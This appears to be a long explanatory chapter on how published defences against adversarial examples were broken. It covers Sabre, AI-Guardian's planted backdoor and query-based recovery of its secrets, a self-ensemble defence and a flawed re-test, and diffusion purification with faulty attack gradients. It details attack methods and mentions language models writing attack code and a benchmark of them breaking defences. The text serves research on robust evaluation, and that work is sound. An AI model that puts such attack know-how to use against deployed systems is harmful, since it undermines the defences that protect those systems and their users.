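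The threat model matters more, because it determines which attacks count, but it does little to justify Sabre's results. An attacker can submit a grey square without knowing anything about the model, so the figure at 0.5 is impossible under any threat model that allows changes of that size. Carlini's other attacks were small corrections to the designers' own test, which already ran the defence and computed gradients for the attacker.

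The first release applied BPDA to a stage that already had a usable slope, and the second left it out at a step whose slope had the wrong sign. Both choices weakened the attack.

### Changes that the paper did not describe

Diallo and Patras said they left the rounding step out of the paper because it was not fundamental to the method and conference papers have limited space. Carlini replied that if the step was necessary for security, the paper should have described it. If it was unnecessary, he argued, the defence should have withstood attacks without it, and the first release did not.

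Lack of space explains why the 19-page paper omitted the rounding, but not why the released code did. The rounding could have been present in the original experiments and dropped by accident when the designers tidied the code for release, and Carlini accepted that code can have bugs after such a clean-up. But the published results would then describe a system that nobody could have rebuilt from either the paper or the first release.

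By the end of May, successive releases had produced three substantially different programs called Sabre, and the paper did not document the changes between them. If a re-tester showed that one program was weak, the designers could answer that the real defence was the next one, so no attack could refute the claim. The published accuracy also did not refer to a definite system. Athalye and colleagues had advised designers to finish a defence before building the adaptive attack, but Sabre was still changing after the conference had accepted the paper.

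Carlini could find these errors only because Diallo and Patras released their code. With only the paper, he could have shown that some figures were impossible but not why, and Diallo and Patras could have blamed any successful attack on mistakes in his reimplementation of Sabre.

### AI-Guardian and peer review

S&P had accepted another defence with impossible results the year before. *AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) reported cutting the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2% while lowering ordinary accuracy by only 0.9%. The defence deliberately plants a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger.

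AI-Guardian has three secrets: a mask $M$ that marks which pixels to keep, a pattern $Z$ that fills in the others, and a permutation $P$ that shuffles the class labels. The trigger combines the first two:

$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z$$

The designers train a model $f$ to give the correct label $y$ for an ordinary image and the shuffled label $P(y)$ for an image with the trigger. To classify a new image, the defence adds the trigger, runs the model and undoes the shuffle. An attacker can study $f$ and query the defended system, but does not know the secrets. Zhu and colleagues expected the trigger to override any adversarial change computed using $f$ alone.

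Some results in the Sabre paper suggested that its evaluation was faulty. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, pointed to attacks that succeeded less than 30% of the time at a max-norm bound of 2.0 (his later blog post gives the bound as 2.5). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. Attack success on MNIST also fell from 20% at a bound of 0.75 to under 10% at a bound of 1, although a larger bound cannot make an attack harder.

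In another reported result, attackers who overwrote the central 90% of the image succeeded less than 15% of the time. Carlini calls this impossible too in his blog post, but he is more careful in his paper. A classifier that looked only at the border would resist such an attack, but it would be useless on MNIST, where nearly every digit lies entirely in the centre.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the trigger had to stay secret and that they had no theoretical guarantee. They had tried existing tools for recovering backdoors, which failed, and argued that an attacker would have to break into the server. Carlini instead recovered the secrets in three steps:

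1. **The mask.** He queried the defended model with a black image, and then with images in which a single pixel was white. If the logits stayed exactly the same, the mask was covering that pixel. On MNIST this takes 785 queries.
2. **The permutation.** Training had taught $f$ to switch from each label to its shuffled partner when the trigger appeared. That made the partner the easiest wrong answer to produce, so ten steps of an attack towards each possible label were enough to identify it.
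3. **The pattern.** He adjusted a guess at $Z$ until the undefended model, given the guessed trigger, reproduced the answers of the defended one. This could reuse the queries from the first step.

The procedure recovered each secret perfectly on 100 models that Carlini had trained as a test. On the designers' own models, with a bound of 0.25, it reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time. The introduction to his paper describes this as a fall in robustness from 98% to 8%, where the 8% is apparently the share of targeted attempts that failed. The designers acknowledged that the attack worked. Carlini had GPT-4, then a leading language model, write all the attack code to his instructions, though he thought he would have been faster writing it himself.

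Sabre and AI-Guardian show that acceptance at S&P did not guarantee even a basic check of the results. Reviewers could hardly have found a misplaced BPDA wrapper in code they may never have run. But the impossible accuracies were in both papers' figures, and Carlini and his co-authors had already published the grey-picture argument in two papers advising evaluators what to look for. Two bad papers in two years are not enough to estimate what share of S&P's accepted defences are unsound, especially since Carlini picked AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure".

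The conference had also published a defence that failed before. It published defensive distillation in 2016 and, a year later, the paper in which Carlini and Wagner defeated it. Carlini suggested that the reviewers, who are volunteers, either lacked the expertise or had too much work to use it. He said that almost any reviewer would call in a specialist to check a claimed proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, but reviewers apparently did not do the same for a claim to have solved adversarial examples.

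Errors are not corrected systematically after publication either. Carlini estimated that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people could have broken these defences, yet he was still doing much of the work himself. He ended his post by offering dinner to anyone who beats him to breaking the next adversarial-example defence accepted at one of four leading security conferences.

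## A self-ensemble defence, with errors in both the test and the re-test

Unlike Sabre, the next defence could not be dismissed by looking at its graphs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a bound of 8/255, without any adversarial training. Three months later, a team of experienced re-testers reported that robust accuracy was near zero, but a bug in their code had let the attack change images by far more than 8/255. After they fixed it, accuracy rose to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, still far below the original claims.

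### Noisy copies, layers and CrossMax

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, then both at Google DeepMind, based their defence on the human eye. The eye jitters constantly, and its resolution is lower away from the centre, so a person looking at a cat gets a stream of slightly different pictures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that this helps protect people from adversarial examples, and they built a rough equivalent into a classifier.

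The defence shrinks a 32-by-32-pixel photograph to 16, 8 and 4 pixels square and enlarges these copies back to full size. It gives the original and the three copies random noise, random shifts of up to 3 pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour. The network receives all four stacked as one input with 12 colour channels instead of 3. For their main results, Fort and Lakshminarayanan took ResNet152, a large network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it a little further on these stacks.

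They also used the network's intermediate layers. In an experiment on a ResNet152 without the noisy copies, they attached a small classifier, called a linear probe, to every layer and then attacked the network's final answer. When the attack changed that answer from dog to car, the probes on most layers still classified the image as a dog, and only those near the end switched. Attacks on an early or middle layer also fooled mainly the layers nearby. The defence therefore combines the predictions from each layer, which the designers called a self-ensemble. But each attack in the experiment targeted a single layer, and an attacker who knew the defence would try to fool many layers at once.

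Averaging the predictions would be risky, because one layer with an enormous logit could outweigh all the others. The designers looked for a better rule in the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so one wild bid does not set the price. Their rule, CrossMax, starts from the logit $z_{n,c}$ that layer $n$ gives to class $c$:

$$a_{n,c} = z_{n,c} - \max_{c'} z_{n,c'}, \qquad b_{n,c} = a_{n,c} - \max_{n'} a_{n',c}, \qquad s_c = \operatorname{median}_n\, b_{n,c}$$

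1. Subtract each layer's largest logit from all of that layer's logits.
2. For each class, subtract the largest value that any layer now gives it.
3. Take the median over the layers as the score for that class. Since early layers are less accurate than late ones, the self-ensemble uses the $k$-th highest value instead of the median.

The class with the highest score wins. In this invented example, an attack on a picture of a dog has fooled only the last of three layers:

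| Layer | Logits for dog, car, cat | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4, 2, 3 | 0, −2, −1 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −3 |
| Last | 1, 20, 0 | −19, 0, −20 | −19, 0, −19 |
| Combined | 3.3, 8, 1.3 (average) | | 0, −2, −3 (median) |

The average gives "car" because of the single logit of 20. CrossMax gives "dog".

In the same example, CrossMax takes the "car" score of −2 from the early layer, so the attacker's gradient for that score depends on that layer alone. Fooling the middle layer would work just as well, since "car" needs two layers out of three, but that layer contributes nothing to the gradient. The "dog" score has a gradient of zero, because a small change to any logit leaves the score at 0. In the real defence, with dozens of layers and fresh noise on every run, the layer that supplies a score can change from one step to the next.

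Fort and Lakshminarayanan knew this and considered it a strength, calling it a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker". The k-winners-take-all network also relied on a selection that kept changing, which hid adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them.

### Why the results looked credible

The figures were high but believable. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.71%, slightly above the new defence, and the best CIFAR-100 model had 42.67%. Each part of the design also seemed to help. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies alone gave 41%, the self-ensemble 53%, and three self-ensembles combined 72%. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100. However, this training used one-step FGSM examples at the full bound, a method known to produce masking.

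The designers tested their defence with AutoAttack rather than a weak attack of their own. They used the version for randomised models, ran it only at the end and did not tune the defence against it. They also checked for gradient masking by replacing the $k$-th highest value in CrossMax with an ordinary average. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, this lowered robust accuracy from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a more drastic fall, and concluded that masking was very unlikely. But both versions kept the noise, so the comparison could not reveal masking caused by it. A drop of almost 19 points from changing only the last step of the calculation is also what one might expect if that step did mask gradients.

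Two details in the tables deserved more attention. The 72% came from 128 test images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 79%, while RobustBench tests its entries on all 10,000. (The designers described their model as third on the leaderboard, but its rules exclude models that behave randomly.)

The tables also list lower figures from individual stages of AutoAttack. For the CIFAR-10 network with noisy copies but no self-ensemble, accuracy was 33% after the first stage and 22% after the second, but the reported figure is 41%. For the best CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training, accuracy was 37% after the second stage, but the reported figure is 48%. The designers measured adversarial accuracy by running the attacked images through the network again, so the difference is probably due to fresh noise, which let the model correctly classify some images that had fooled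 it before. Scoring a randomised model on a fresh run is reasonable, but the gap suggests that the attack had not averaged over enough noise to find images that fooled the model reliably.

### Gradients that make sense to people

The most persuasive evidence was visual. An attack on an ordinary classifier usually adds what looks like noise, but when Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their own model, the changes looked meaningful. To turn a pear into an apple, the attack drew an edge that divided the fruit into two apples. It turned a cloud into snow on a mountain, and gave an elephant green skin and spikes to make it a dinosaur. Starting from plain grey, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures of the CIFAR-100 classes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis": if attacks on a model typically look meaningful to people, the model will be robust.

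This drew on earlier research. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained models look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary models, as *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) recounts. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found the same in models defended by randomised smoothing. But neither finding shows that only robust models have such gradients.

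Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training classifiers directly to have perceptually aligned gradients. The models became significantly more robust, and better alignment brought more robustness. This supports a link between aligned gradients and robustness, at least for models trained this way, but it doesn't show that a model's robust accuracy can be inferred from how its gradients look, particularly if the model acquired them in some other way.

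The self-ensemble's use of several resolutions probably explains why attacks on it produced recognisable pictures. One pixel of the 4-by-4 version covers an 8-by-8 block of the original, so a gradient passing back through it spreads over 64 pixels and tends to produce large, smooth shapes rather than fine noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got recognisable pictures when they attacked ordinary pretrained ImageNet classifiers with changes built up from many resolutions, adding noise and shifts. Those classifiers had no defence, so the attack's own noise and mixture of resolutions must have made the pictures recognisable.

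The pear, cloud and elephant attacks were also allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the 8/255 bound at which the designers had measured robustness. They show what following the gradient produces when large changes are allowed. Changes within 8/255 could still fool the model, though they looked less meaningful.

### The first re-test and its moving bound

In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. Their attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each improving on the images from the previous round, and lowered robust accuracy to near zero.

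Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which strictly tracked the size of each change, and got different results. He then found the reason in the team's code. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that PGD itself was correct. After each step, it adjusted any pixel that differed by more than 8/255 from the image it had been given, bringing the difference back within that limit. But from the second round on, the program gave PGD the previous round's output instead of the original photograph.

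Let $x_0$ be the original image, $x_r$ the output of round $r$, $u$ the image that PGD is working on, and $s$ the sign of the gradient. The operator $\Pi_c$ moves every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its value in an image $c$. The table compares the two updates and shows how each changes a pixel whose original value is 100 on the 0–255 scale.

| | Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each PGD step in round $r$ | $u \leftarrow \Pi_{x_0}(u+\alpha s)$ | $u \leftarrow \Pi_{x_{r-1}}(u+\alpha s)$ |
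| Permitted values after round 1 | 92 to 108 | 92 to 108 |
| After round 2 | 92 to 108 | 84 to 116 |
| After round 4 | 92 to 108 | 68 to 132 |
| After round 20 | 92 to 108 | 0 to 255 |

Each faulty round can add another $\epsilon$, so after $n$ rounds the only guarantee is

$$\|x_n - x_0\|_\infty \;\le\; \sum_{r=1}^{n}\|x_r - x_{r-1}\|_\infty \;\le\; n\epsilon$$

With 20 rounds of 8/255, the limit is 160/255. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after the first round and about 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255 after the next three. One finished image in his note differs from the original by 83/255 and is obviously distorted. From the sixteenth round on, the limit was loose enough for the attack to replace any photograph with the plain grey picture that had exposed Sabre. An accuracy near zero under such changes is very little evidence of how robust the defence is at 8/255.

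Someone reading only the PGD function would have found nothing wrong, because it contained a proper limit, and a single-round test would also have passed. The team also had reason to expect the result, since nearly every defence of this kind had failed before. Re-testers in that position have little reason to suspect a successful attack, just as designers have little reason to suspect a failed one.

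Zhang agreed with Fort's diagnosis by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the error two days later, calling it "an unfortunate mistake". That same month, Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop.

### The corrected figures

Zhang and colleagues published a corrected version in February 2025 under a more neutral title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Christian Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had joined the team. Their tests used 100 images and ten runs on a model trained from the designers' public code.

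| Evaluation at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adaptive attack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| First re-test, with the bug | near zero | near zero |
| Corrected re-test | about 11% | about 14% |
| Fort's test of a larger model | not reported | over 20% |

The corrected attack still removed more than two-thirds of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-100 and more than four-fifths on CIFAR-10. The team found that both the random noise and CrossMax masked gradients. The standard remedy for the noise is EoT, and for CrossMax it is to average the layers' logits while searching for an adversarial image, then test that image on the real defence. In the three-layer example, averaging would give every layer an equal share of the gradient, including the middle layer that CrossMax had cut off.

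An ordinary network would have had 0% accuracy under attack at this bound, so part of the designers' idea may work. But Mądry's 2017 CIFAR-10 model keeps 44%, four times as much as this defence.

Fort objected that the re-testers had attacked a demonstration model from a public notebook, not the strongest version of the defence. He attacked a self-ensemble that used all 54 layers of ResNet152, keeping every change within 8/255. He measured a "preliminary" accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, but his note does not give the number of images or the attack settings.

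The gap between the two CIFAR-100 figures could be partly due to chance, because the team tested only 100 images. Ten runs average out the defence's randomness but not the effect of which images were chosen. An accuracy of 14% on 100 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 22%. The larger model may also be somewhat better. If Fort's figure was near 20%, his own test found less than half of the 48% accuracy reported in the original paper. A stronger attack could lower the team's figure or Fort's further.

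### Whether some successful attacks should count

Fort also questioned the assumption in robustness tests that a change of 8/255 never alters what a person would see, and so leaves the original label correct. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed two images that had been altered within this limit and had fooled his model. One was a house that the model now called a road, and the other was a sea that it called a mountain. He gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from, and most agreed with the model. He argued that if people make the same mistake, it may be wrong to count it as a failure of the model.

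The bound allows visible changes. In human trials reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognised more than 80% of images altered at 8/255 as altered, and a majority at 4/255. But a person can notice that a picture of a house has been altered and still see a house. Fort's evidence does concern which class people see, but it consists of two images that he chose, shown to an audience with a restricted list of answers. He doesn't report how the audience classified the unaltered photographs, and some CIFAR images, which are only 32 pixels wide, are hard to recognise even when unaltered.

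Even if Fort is right about some images, this would explain the low accuracy only if people also misread a large share of the images the model got wrong, and he says only that this happened "not infrequently". Any allowance for such images would also have to apply to every other model on the leaderboard. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had compared their defence with those models under the usual rule, which counts any wrong answer on an image perturbed by up to 8/255 against the model.

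### Checking the finished images

The team had relied on the attack program to enforce the bound, but the program measured the bound from the wrong image. Comparing each finished image with its original would have exposed the error.

Zhang and colleagues now make this check in a separate script. The attack can use any number of rounds, restarts or stand-ins before it outputs a final set of images. The script compares these images with the untouched originals and measures the real defence's accuracy on them. It doesn't use the attack's own record of where each round began, so an error in that record can no longer inflate the success rate.

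*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests how well language models can break published defences on their own, separates the two jobs in much the same way. The language model receives the defence's paper and code, a correct way of running it, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images. It must return 1,000 altered images within the bound. The benchmark then scores the defence on those images, regardless of how the language model made them.

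A separate check of this kind catches attacks that exceed the perturbation limit, but it cannot detect an attack that is too weak. AutoAttack, used in the original evaluation of the self-ensemble, was too weak. It stayed within the 8/255 limit but missed most of the adversarial examples. The original evaluation also passed only 60% of a unit test meant to expose weak attacks.

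## Diffusion purification, tested with the wrong gradients

Diffusion purification is another randomised defence whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated. It cleans each image with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for its version, DiffPure. Researchers who computed better gradients later measured 46% to 48%. The figure falls to about 17% if the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

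### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure starts partway through this process. It takes the image $x_a$, which an attacker may have altered, and adds a moderate amount of noise in one go:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noising time $t^*$ increases. The model then removes the noise in about 100 small steps on CIFAR-10. Each step also adds a little fresh noise, so the same input gives a slightly different picture every time.

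With a common noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.90 at the setting used for CIFAR-10. This gives noise with a typical size of 0.32 on the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models use for pixels. An adversarial change of 8/255 comes to 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is about five times as large.

Nie and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distributions of ordinary and attacked images after noising for time $t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them never grows as $t$ increases. With enough noise, attacked images would be statistically similar to ordinary ones, and a denoiser trained on ordinary images should remove the attack. But too much noise also destroys the image's content, so $t^*$ has to stay small. At a small $t^*$, the theorem guarantees only that the two distributions are no further apart than they were before noising. It doesn't limit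 what the denoiser does with the remaining difference, and an attacker can search for changes that survive both noising and denoising.

In the published results, DiffPure beat the best comparable model adversarially trained without extra data by about 5 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept between 40.93% and 44.39% accuracy, depending on the classifier. It also needed no retraining and seemed to work against kinds of attack it had not been prepared for. When attackers warped CIFAR-10 images by shifting pixels slightly, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a model adversarially trained on max-norm changes kept 4.8%.

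The evaluation was careful for its time. Nie's team ran AutoAttack with EoT, averaging over 20 purifications per step, and computed gradients through the purifier. But one experiment hinted at a problem. When the team used a denoising method that adds no fresh noise, accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) later ran a stronger attack on a similar pair of methods and measured robust accuracy of 45.83% with fresh noise and 41.21% without it. Most of the original gap apparently arose because the earlier attack was poorly suited to randomness.

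### Four ways to get a gradient

To backpropagate through the purifier, an attacker needs the slopes of every denoising step, and each step runs a large neural network. Ordinary software keeps the internal results of all the steps in memory until the backward pass, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried this on a related purifier and ran out of graphics memory beyond 150 steps. Evaluators have used four ways around the problem:

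- BPDA treats the whole purification as if it left the image unchanged.
- The adjoint method, which Nie's team used, solves a second equation backwards from the finished image to recover the gradient. It is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.
- A surrogate replaces, for example, 100 small denoising steps with 10 larger ones, which fit in memory. This gives the gradient of a slightly different defence.
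- Checkpointing saves only the image after each step. On the backward pass, the program reruns one step from its saved image, computes the slope and discards the rest. The result is exact if each rerun matches the original step, and the price is roughly one extra forward pass.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed how much the choice of gradient matters. Under PGD with EoT, DiffPure had 74.38% robust accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used a surrogate. GDMP, a purifier that keeps steering the denoised picture back towards the input, had 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate attack.

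They found that AutoAttack was weaker than plain PGD, leaving DiffPure with 63.60%, and recommended PGD with EoT for this type of defence. The weaker result may be due to how they ran AutoAttack, since Du and colleagues later found almost no difference between PGD and AutoAttack's version of PGD when both had exact gradients.

Li and colleagues used checkpointing and 200 steps of PGD to reduce robust accuracy to 45.83%. Doubling either the number of steps or the number of purifications per step changed the result by less than half a point. *DiffAttack*, which added a loss at each denoising step to make the denoising deviate, had already reported in 2023 that it succeeded where general-purpose attacks had failed, reducing robust accuracy to 46.88%. Several methods had therefore produced nearly the same figure, about 24 points below the original claim.

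Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that even these attacks were too weak. They thought that the purifications an attacker could not exploit pulled EoT's average gradient in unhelpful directions, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. They reported that it needed only 10 to 30 steps.

### Five faults in the attack code

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, went through the code behind earlier attacks and described five gradient faults. For most of them they computed a correct gradient $g$ and a faulty one $\hat g$ for a single CIFAR-10 image, and reported the relative error:

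$$\frac{\|g-\hat g\|_2}{\|g\|_2}$$

An error of 1, or 100%, is as large as the gradient itself. These measurements show how badly each fault distorted the gradient, but not how many points of robust accuracy it added.

Earlier attacks used too few noise samples, averaging the gradient over 10 to 20 purifications per step. Kassis and colleagues repeated the gradient estimate 20 times for each sample size and found that the spread kept shrinking until about 64 samples. The effect on accuracy may be small, given that Li and colleagues gained only 0.2 points by going from 20 samples to 40.

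**Mismatched times.** The denoiser takes the current time as an input because it removes different amounts of noise at different times. A widely used software library converts the starting time to another number format, which can change its value slightly. For example, 0.1 stored in 32 bits becomes about 0.1000000015. If the checkpointing code doesn't do the same conversion, each rerun uses a slightly different time from the original step. These mismatches build up over the steps, and the relative error passed 90% at $t^* = 0.03$ and reached 100% at 0.1, DiffPure's setting.

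Kassis and colleagues took this to mean that the faulty gradient was nearly at right angles to the true one, but the size of the error doesn't show that. A gradient pointing in the right direction but twice as long would also have an error of 100%, and it wouldn't affect PGD, which ignores length. They also inferred that several earlier programs had this fault, but didn't confirm it for each attack.

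**The rerun did not reproduce all the randomness.** In plain DiffPure, the fresh noise is only added at each step, so it drops out of the slope, and failing to reproduce it does little harm. In a guided purifier, the guidance can depend on the noise, and a rerun with different noise would then give the wrong slope. The team also found that graphics software sometimes did the same calculation in a different way on the rerun. For DiffPure, this caused a relative error of only 0.007%.

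**Missing guidance gradients.** In GDMP, the input is the starting point for the noising and also steers every denoising step. Earlier attacks accounted for only the first effect when computing gradients. The guidance is itself a gradient, so accounting for the second effect requires the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't track by default. At GDMP's usual setting, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times as large as the true gradient.

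Wang and colleagues' code misapplied Lee and Kim's surrogate method, which uses the same long steps on both the forward and backward passes. The code ran the denoising in steps half as long and saved the images, then on the backward pass applied gradients meant for the long steps to those images. At the code's settings, the relative error was about 100%.

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the defence. MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that omits the guidance gradients has no useful gradient. Its designers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

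For DiffPure, the correction made much less difference. When the final image was purified once, DiffPure's accuracy under the corrected attack was 48.05%. That is 14 points lower than another team had found with supposedly exact gradients, but no lower than Lee and Kim's result from an approximation that takes less compute. Kassis's attack took only 10 steps in this test, however, compared with 200 for Lee and Kim's. The cleanest comparison changed only the gradient. Under a majority vote over ten purifications, accuracy was 43.75% with the surrogate and 39.45% with exact gradients, a difference of about 11 images out of 256.

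Du and colleagues found a much larger effect in a related purifier that cleans images in 1,500 small steps with an energy-based model, an older type of generative model. The original 2021 paper reported a score of 54.90% for this defence. A smoothed version scored 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under exact gradients. Mitch Hill, one of the three researchers who re-tested the defence, had helped design the original.

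### One run or many

DiffPure normally purifies an image once and accepts the classifier's answer. Most evaluations did the same with the attacked image and recorded whether the answer was right. But the answer varies from run to run. Suppose that each purification of an attacked image gives a wrong answer with probability $p = 0.3$. A test with one run per image would report about 70% robust accuracy. An attacker who can submit the image $n$ times succeeds at least once with probability

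$$1-(1-p)^n$$

if the runs are independent. For ten tries this is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%.

A defence can also score 70% in a quite different way, by failing every time on 30% of images and never on the rest. A single run per image cannot tell the two apart:

| Invented defence | One run | Ten tries, one failure is enough | Majority vote over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image fails 30% of the time | 70% | 3% | nearly 100% |
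| 30% of images always fail | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues called the danger in the first row "resubmit risk". It matters less for a login page, which can lock someone out after ten attempts, than for a spam filter, because a spammer can usually send the same picture repeatedly.

Wang's protocol therefore counts an image as broken if any of several purifications, typically ten, leads to a wrong answer. Kassis and colleagues applied it to DiffPure with their corrected gradients and measured a robust accuracy of 17.19%, whereas Wang's code had given 36.91% for a similar attack. GDMP fell to 7.03%. The *DiffHammer* attack, rerun with corrected gradients, reduced DiffPure to 10.16%. Kassis and colleagues attributed the difference between *DiffHammer* and the standard attack to random variation, but 18 images out of 256 is a rather large difference to arise by chance. *DiffHammer* had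 no advantage on GDMP.

These figures are harsh on the defence in one respect, because an image could count as broken after one failure in as many as 1,000 runs. The attack ran for up to 100 steps, and the team tried ten purifications after each step, stopping at the first wrong answer. The 89.06% accuracy on unaltered images came from a single run per image, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures under attack. Even an unaltered photograph that the system gets wrong 1% of the time would have a nearly 10% chance of failing at least once in ten tries.

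Du and colleagues objected to this way of counting because an attack that stops the first time the defence happens to fail may produce an image that rarely fools it again. They instead saved the finished images and purified each one afresh, up to 50 times, averaging the classifier's outputs. On this recheck, accuracy under *DiffAttack* rose from the published 46.88% to 61.57%. Their own exact-gradient attack left DiffPure with 45.69% accuracy on a single fresh run and 42.75% when outputs were averaged over 50 runs.

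Both methods of counting are reasonable, but they apply to different attackers. An attacker who can try as often as they like needs only one success, while one who has to prepare an image in advance and submit it once needs an image that the model misclassifies most of the time.

### Majority voting and a smoother attack

A defender can reduce the resubmit risk by purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote. In the invented defence where every image fails 30% of the time, voting removes nearly all the errors. But voting also makes errors permanent for any image that fails more than half the time.

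Kassis and colleagues found that voting restored part of DiffPure's accuracy. These are the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though the teams used different sets of images and two different sizes of classifier:

| Re-test | Gradient | How the image was judged | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | one run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | one run | 46.84% |
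| Kassis and colleagues | exact | one run | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | any failure in ten runs, after every step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | majority of 128 | 47.72% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | average of 50 | 42.75% |

With voting or averaging, DiffPure is therefore about as robust as Mądry's 2017 model, which keeps 44% accuracy, and far less robust than the best adversarially trained models. It also keeps some robustness against repeated tries. Its accuracy stayed at about 17% when Kassis and colleagues raised the number of purifications per step from 10 to 128, so roughly a sixth of the images seem to resist this attack reliably.

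The same team then built an attack that defeated majority voting. Ordinary attacks change each pixel more or less separately, producing a fine speckle that the purifier's noise can mask. The new attack passes the image through a series of filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, using weights learned separately for every pixel. The resulting changes spread smoothly over larger areas and survive the noise. The attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet, with a vote over 8 purifications, and to about 3% on CIFAR-10, with a vote over 128. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better, at 0.78%.

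This attack limits the change to a picture by LPIPS instead of the max-norm, so its result doesn't contradict any figure for 8/255. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look by comparing their features inside a neural network, and Kassis and colleagues took their threshold from earlier work instead of testing it on people. The result does count against the broader claim that purification protects against unforeseen attacks, which was one of DiffPure's main attractions.

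Kassis and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. The denoiser, like the classifier, is a neural network, and an attack that follows the full gradient steers it towards producing pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Earlier researchers had treated the purifier as a fixed filter that an attacker must get past. The theorem describes what such an attack optimises but doesn't establish how far an attacker can get within a given bound, so the case against DiffPure at 8/255 still rests on the experiments.

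### Attackers with less knowledge or computing power

Purification does much better against weaker attackers. GDMP kept 90.06% accuracy against an attack that ignored the purifier. Under BPDA, Du and colleagues measured 80% for DiffPure on a single run and 86% averaged over 50 runs. Li and colleagues' ADBM retrains the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes. They reported an average gain of 4.4 points over DiffPure under their own strong attack. They also reported that ADBM did much better than adversarial training against unfamiliar types of attack, and did well against attackers who could only query the system or transfer images from another model.

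Exact-gradient attacks also take a lot of computing time. On the graphics card that Kassis and colleagues used, one attack step on a CIFAR-10 image took about 17 seconds with 10 noise samples and 53 seconds with 128. A full 100-step attack on one image would therefore take between half an hour and an hour and a half, although many attacks succeed sooner. This might deter someone who has to attack thousands of images, but an attacker who needs only one can prepare it in advance. Kassis and colleagues have also published their tools, so an attacker no longer needs to write the difficult code. The defender has to purify every image, hostile or not, which takes over 5 seconds for one purification and over 26 seconds for a vote of 128. Nie and colleagues acknowledged from the start that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use.

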